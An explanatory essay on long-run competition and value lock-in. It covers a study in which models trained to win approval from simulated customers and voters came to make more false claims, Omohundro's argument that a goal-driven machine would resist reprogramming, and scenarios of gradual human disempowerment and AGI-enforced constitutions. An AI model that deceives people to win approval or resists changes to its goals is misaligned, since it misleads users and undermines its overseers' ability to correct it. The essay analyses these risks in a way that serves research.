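For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then chose between them. The researchers trained the first model to produce messages like the one the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the messages. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

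The table shows the results of text feedback. The win rate is how often the trained model beat its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged how many messages contained each kind of harmful content.

| Harmful content | Model | Win rate after training | Messages affected before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
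| Disinformation in campaigns | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

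Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training even though they became more popular.

The trade-off was less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that increased sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

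Deception also can't explain most of the models' success. With text feedback, Llama made false claims in about 0.3 more of every 100 sales pitches. Even if each of these pitches went from an even chance of winning to a certainty, they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation explains at most about 1.6 points of a 7.5-point rise. The judge may have missed subtler exaggerations, but a seller could probably have removed the false claims and kept nearly all of the extra sales. By the earlier calculation, a value that reduces sales this little could survive a lot of competition.

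Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions. El and Zou showed them 925 pairs of descriptions, and they chose the trained model's 56.2% of the time. The increase in harmful content was less consistent. The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of personality. False sales claims and populist rhetoric increased again, by an average of 18% and 19%. But disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%.

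The study shows that training a model to win approval can make it more deceptive when nobody has asked for deception, but it can't show how far this would go. Extrapolating from its results is no more reliable than projecting Iceland's genetic trend over thousands of years. If false claims in Llama's pitches rose by another 14% with every round of training, more than half of all pitches would contain them after 24 rounds, but the models went through their training data only once. The simulated customers also never discovered that a product was not as described, whereas real customers return goods, warn their friends and sue.

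A better test of long-run selection would have many models compete for hundreds of rounds, with customers who remember which sellers cheated them and with the least successful sellers removed. If deception settled at 3%, honest selling would have survived. If deception kept rising, or if every honest seller disappeared, that would be good evidence of value erosion. Rules could also change the outcome. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system blocked the attempt, but they found no similar restriction on sales or social media.

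### Losing control without a rebellion

People might lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so businesses have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers willing to obey. Cultures need people to pass them on, so a belief that killed everyone who held it would disappear.

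If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, none of these things would depend on people any more. Competition would push everyone to replace people with AI. A company that required human approval for each decision would be slower than its rivals, and a country that relied on human soldiers might be weaker than its neighbours.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until they could no longer afford to live.

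A government could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The researchers compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, making the companies harder to restrain.

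*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who lose their jobs can still vote and protest, and they might slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies and governments would have strong reasons to resist a slowdown. But people have the most influence at the start of the process, so the outcome depends heavily on how early they notice that they are losing power.

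People can also have power without being needed. Pensioners and shareholders receive income without working because the law protects what they own. If people owned all the AI companies, their total income could rise even if wages fell to zero, though those who owned nothing would need help from the rest. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

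If owners let AI make all the decisions now to keep up with their rivals, people might be unable to take back control later, even if the owners had planned for it.

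## What could keep values in place for a very long time?

Competition can erode values only while it continues and losing has serious consequences. Assadi examines three conditions that might end competition or make it harmless: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and defences so strong that a group can safely ignore its rivals.

Without at least one of these, Assadi finds it hard to see how we could avoid an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a lasting direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election, because both count as choices.

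### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is the change from hunting and gathering to farming. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Stone Age societies could not have agreed to stop this, because they had no way to coordinate across a continent.

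The reason anyone started farming is less obvious. According to *Spread of the cycles*, early farming often returned fewer calories than foraging for the same effort. But wild food is limited, so each extra forager finds less, while farmers with plenty of land to clear get about the same return however many there are.

Suppose each forager collects 30 − N/10 units of food a day when N people forage in a valley, and each farmer grows 15. If 100 people live there, they all forage and get 20 each. If the population rises to 300, half of them farm and everyone gets 15. Every family has made the best choice open to it, but they are all worse off than their ancestors. The 300 people can drive 100 foragers out of the next valley.

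Skeletons suggest that farming often made people less healthy. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review in which 14 analyses from several continents found that people had become shorter. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the poorer health to a narrower diet, a higher risk of famine and more infection in permanent settlements.

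In some regions, though, people stayed the same height or grew taller, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* cites research that found less clear differences between foragers and farmers. But farming could spread without improving anyone's health. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* suggests that it may have spread because it helped people have more children.

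The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. We can't know what Stone Age people would have chosen if they had foreseen everything that followed, including modern medicine. But farming shows that competition can transform nearly everyone's life without anyone deciding that it should.

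Many practices survive today even though they seem to be a competitive disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi warns that this may be temporary. Technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to each stage. If technology stopped changing, selection would have much longer to do so.

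### World government

A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage but that almost nobody wants to spread. Political units have grown over time, from small bands to city-states to superpowers, so it may be reasonable to expect a world government eventually. But no state has ever ruled the world, and one that did would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for at most 0.1% of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

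Countries might voluntarily create a world government by giving international organisations the power to enforce their decisions. At present these organisations mostly rely on rewards. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power but withholds this help if it finds them trying to build nuclear weapons.

One country might instead conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. That is a larger rise than the comparison supports. Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%, and reaching 95% would require a relative increase more than six times as large. Even with 95% of the world economy,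 a country might not be able to conquer rivals with nuclear weapons.

Forethought, a research organisation, describes a faster route in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. If the first project to build AGI could quickly make it far more capable, the project might be able to disarm every other military and prevent anyone from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended to create one. This depends on very fast progress and on rivals failing to respond in time, for example by threatening war or cutting off supplies for computer chips.

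### Agreements between rivals

Independent groups can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. Each fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved to the next one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the system themselves, which is easier in a small community where people can see one another's boats than among powers that hide their weapons.

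Secrecy can prevent agreement even when both sides would benefit from it. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each country 10. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave the first between 50 and 70. But if each secretly believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of the territory can give both that much.

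Even if the two countries agree on the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. If the first country accepts 60 and the extra territory raises its chance of winning a later war to 80%, fighting would then be worth 70 to it, so it would have a reason to demand more. The second country can foresee this and may prefer to fight right away.

One remedy is for each side to deposit money with a neutral party and lose it if it breaks the agreement. A deposit of 20 would outweigh the first country's gain of 10. Assadi also discusses "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. But a rival could sabotage the design. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but helped one side cheat. The winning program could wrongly identify an object containing very little nuclear material as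 a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems will cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code, as some people expect. If these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about what another system will do from its code than we learn about a person from a brain scan.

Agreement would also be easier if people wanted similar things or had less to gain from fighting. Suppose that a person's wellbeing is the logarithm of their income divided by the income needed for bare subsistence, and that death counts as zero. A war that offers an even chance of doubling their income or dying is then worthwhile only if they have less than twice subsistence income, so prosperity favours peace in this case. But if the chance of dying is only 10%, war is worthwhile for anyone with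 less than 512 times subsistence income. Future minds may also lose interest in extra wealth more slowly than people do.

### Strong defences

If defence is easy enough, groups can keep their values without any agreement between them. Before ocean-going ships reached them, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, could keep their way of life while farmers took over the continents. Patient groups could compete as hard as anyone until they were as safe as those islanders were, and then live as they liked.

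The islands were safe only until navigation improved, and castles only until attackers had better weapons. A defensive advantage would last longer if technology had stopped changing. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that if the first owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely, the original division would matter enormously. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest.

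But strong defences would not stop competition within a group. A star system that no outsider could conquer might still fill up with the inhabitants that copied themselves fastest.

Assadi combines the three conditions in a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

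If we give each condition a 60% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the bound is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Raising each chance to about 79% would bring the bound below 1%. These chances should be that a condition arises early enough and then lasts, because a treaty that collapses after 500 years only delays the problem. The bound would be lower if it included the possibility that humanity dies out first.

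### The singleton remedy

Bostrom considers changing what competition rewards as a more direct way to avoid the losses it could cause. He rejects the alternative of preventing dangerous types from arising. Error checks could eliminate random mutations, but new kinds of mind could still appear as individuals learned, grew and combined their abilities in unexpected ways. Preventing this might require a "fossilized world" with no experiments and no social change. The dangerous types may also already exist, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

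A society could instead tax the traits it does not want to spread and subsidise the ones it does. In the earlier example, pure competitors grow their wealth at 2% a year, while people who also spend on things they value, such as music, grow theirs at 1.8%. If the two groups are equally rich, transferring 0.1% of the competitors' wealth to the other group each year makes both grow at 1.9%, so neither group's share of wealth changes.

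But a neighbouring state of pure competitors that does not make this transfer still grows at 2%, so its wealth relative to the first state's doubles about every 700 years. Selection now acts on states instead of individuals, and Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a single decision-making order at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its control. It could be a government, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

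The disadvantage is that its mistakes would last too. Suppose ten independent states each have a 10% chance of becoming tyrannies. On average, one of them does, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. With a single world state, there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under tyranny. Its citizens also couldn't flee abroad, copy ideas from better-run countries or hope that a more successful neighbour would overtake it.

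A singleton that wanted to stay in power might prefer stagnation. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global tyranny could avoid all change without falling behind anyone. Hanson adds that legal systems, software and firms seem to decay with age, so a world government without rivals might gradually work worse. The lack of rivals could affect intelligence as well as values. Intelligence may be worth having because rivals keep inventing new tactics, and a singleton that removed them would have to preserve its people's abilities deliberately, perhaps with the layered safeguards discussed earlier.

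A singleton might reduce these dangers by encouraging different societies within it. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies with a temporary constitution that its members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes so that, if digital people could vote, no country could take control by making more of them than anyone else. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

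### Storing values without errors

Whoever controlled such an order would still need its values to survive. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI could make value lock-in technically possible, meaning a state in which some set of values stays dominant for a very long time. In the past, rulers have died, their successors have disagreed with them, and written laws have captured only part of what lawmakers wanted. But a digital mind need not age, and people could copy it exactly.

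Forethought's essay describes how rulers could keep values in place by training an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. They would give the AGI control of the police and the army, or make sure that all military machines obey the constitution. They would also store copies of the AGI in several places. Whenever they built or retrained a system, they would reload the original AGI and have it check that the new system had the same goals. MacAskill compares this with being able to ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton how to interpret the US Constitution.

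Even unreliable storage can preserve information very well if there are enough copies. Suppose that each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping every year. At the end of the year, a computer compares the copies, takes the majority value for each bit and corrects the rest. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have flipped:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance of an error falls quickly as the number of copies increases:

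| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong about a given bit in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 21 | 1 in 31 million billion |

With 21 copies, a file of a billion bits would have about a 3% chance of even one error in a million years, provided the copies kept being compared and repaired. If nobody compared them for 70 years, about 38% of the bits in each copy would be wrong, and a majority vote would give the wrong value for about one bit in eight. As with layered safeguards, a shared fault would defeat the system, because a majority vote can't correct an error that is the same in all 21 copies.

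### Old values and new situations

Storing values exactly does not settle how they apply to new situations. Suppose a constitution guarantees every person one vote, and 10,000 years later someone makes a million copies of their own mind the day before an election. Every word of the constitution has survived, but its text does not determine whether the copies can vote.

Storing a whole mind helps more than storing a text, because people can ask it what it thinks. But a mind from 10,000 years ago would first have to learn about copying, elections and everything else that had changed. Learning this might change its values, and its answer could depend on who taught it. Two exact copies that heard the arguments in different orders might reach opposite conclusions, and both would have an equal claim to speak for the founders.

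Small departures can build up. Suppose one new kind of question arises every century, and each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing from what the founders would have wanted. The chance of no departure in 100,000 years is about 37%. Checking with the original mind could stop errors from accumulating, since each answer would start from that mind instead of from the last answer. But that works only if the original mind can understand the new question well enough to notice a mistake.

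### Would agents protect their own goals?

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that most agents with goals would resist having those goals changed. For example, a machine might have the single goal of preserving forests, and its owner might want to reprogram it to produce timber. The machine predicts that 900 forests will survive if it keeps its present goal and 100 if it doesn't. It judges both futures by its present goal, so it prefers to keep that goal, even though it would be content with 100 forests after the change.

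This gives an agent a reason to protect its goals, but it might not understand its own workings well enough to know which changes are safe. It might also have a good reason to accept a change. If a more powerful neighbour will burn down every forest unless the machine agrees to produce some timber, agreeing is the best way to preserve forests. The argument also applies less clearly to people, who often want to change what they care about. Someone may wish to become less jealous, or to find out whether their moral views are wrong.

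People may eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and desires. MacAskill imagines someone who chooses to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to do so. Because of that second desire, later arguments would probably not change their mind. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" for people who want to change themselves without losing what they value. They would authorise someone they trust, perhaps a copy of themselves, to reverse any change their earlier self would not have approved.

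### From ten years in power to millions

Rulers don't need a perfect plan to stay in power forever. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

As with self-destruction, whether it works depends on how quickly the danger falls. If the government has a 10% chance of failing in each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of surviving 20 periods, or about 10 million years. Its chance of lasting indefinitely is zero. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

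Several of the changes that used to end regimes might stop. Rulers might no longer die, and they might choose the values of new minds, or even of their children. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal. If people had already invented everything possible, no new weapon or machine would upset the balance of power. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that decisions made within our lifetimes will affect the world for as long as civilisation lasts.

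This argument is about what technology might allow, and the historical evidence is mixed. Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. The crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 killed about 200,000 people, and the Cathar religion had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But destroying a rival belief doesn't ensure that one's own will last, and no government has lasted anywhere near a million years.

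### Politics and distance

The people who create a lock-in have to agree on what to lock in. While they are building the system, anyone who can secretly alter its instructions could gain permanent power, so every faction has a reason to try. Copying one person exactly doesn't remove this problem. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government, the army and the police with copies of himself. But if Stalin wanted to be in charge personally, each copy would want the same for itself, and the copies would be rivals.

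Distance makes control harder. A colony 50,000 light-years from the capital would wait 100,000 years for an answer to a question. A local copy of the founding AGI could decide sooner, but thousands of copies would face different cases and might interpret the same constitution differently. By the time they compared their decisions, some might be unwilling to change theirs.

Bostrom proposes sending out only colonists who want to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass on that desire. If each new colony had a one in a million chance of being disloyal, 100 billion colonies would include about 100,000 disloyal ones. He therefore suggests improving the checks on new colonies as technology advances. Suppose a singleton first founds one colony with a one in 1,000 chance of disloyalty. In each later round, it founds twice as many colonies, each with a quarter of the previous round's risk. The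 expected number of disloyal colonies over all time is then only 0.002. This calculation ignores colonies that become disloyal later, and the checks could not keep improving at that rate once technology had reached its limits.

### The cost of preventing change

A lock-in could succeed technically and still be a moral disaster. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. We have no reason to think ours is the first generation without serious moral mistakes. MacAskill notes that moral progress may depend partly on new people growing up with fresh views, just as the physicist Max Planck thought that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If parents could choose their children's values, this process might end even without a dictator.

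People could try to lock in a procedure instead of a set of conclusions. A constitution might guarantee open debate and prevent anyone from taking permanent control, while leaving every other law open to change. That would reduce the risk of preserving our mistakes, but it would give less protection against competition. For example, if people who didn't care about music had more children than those who did, they would eventually have the votes to end a music subsidy.
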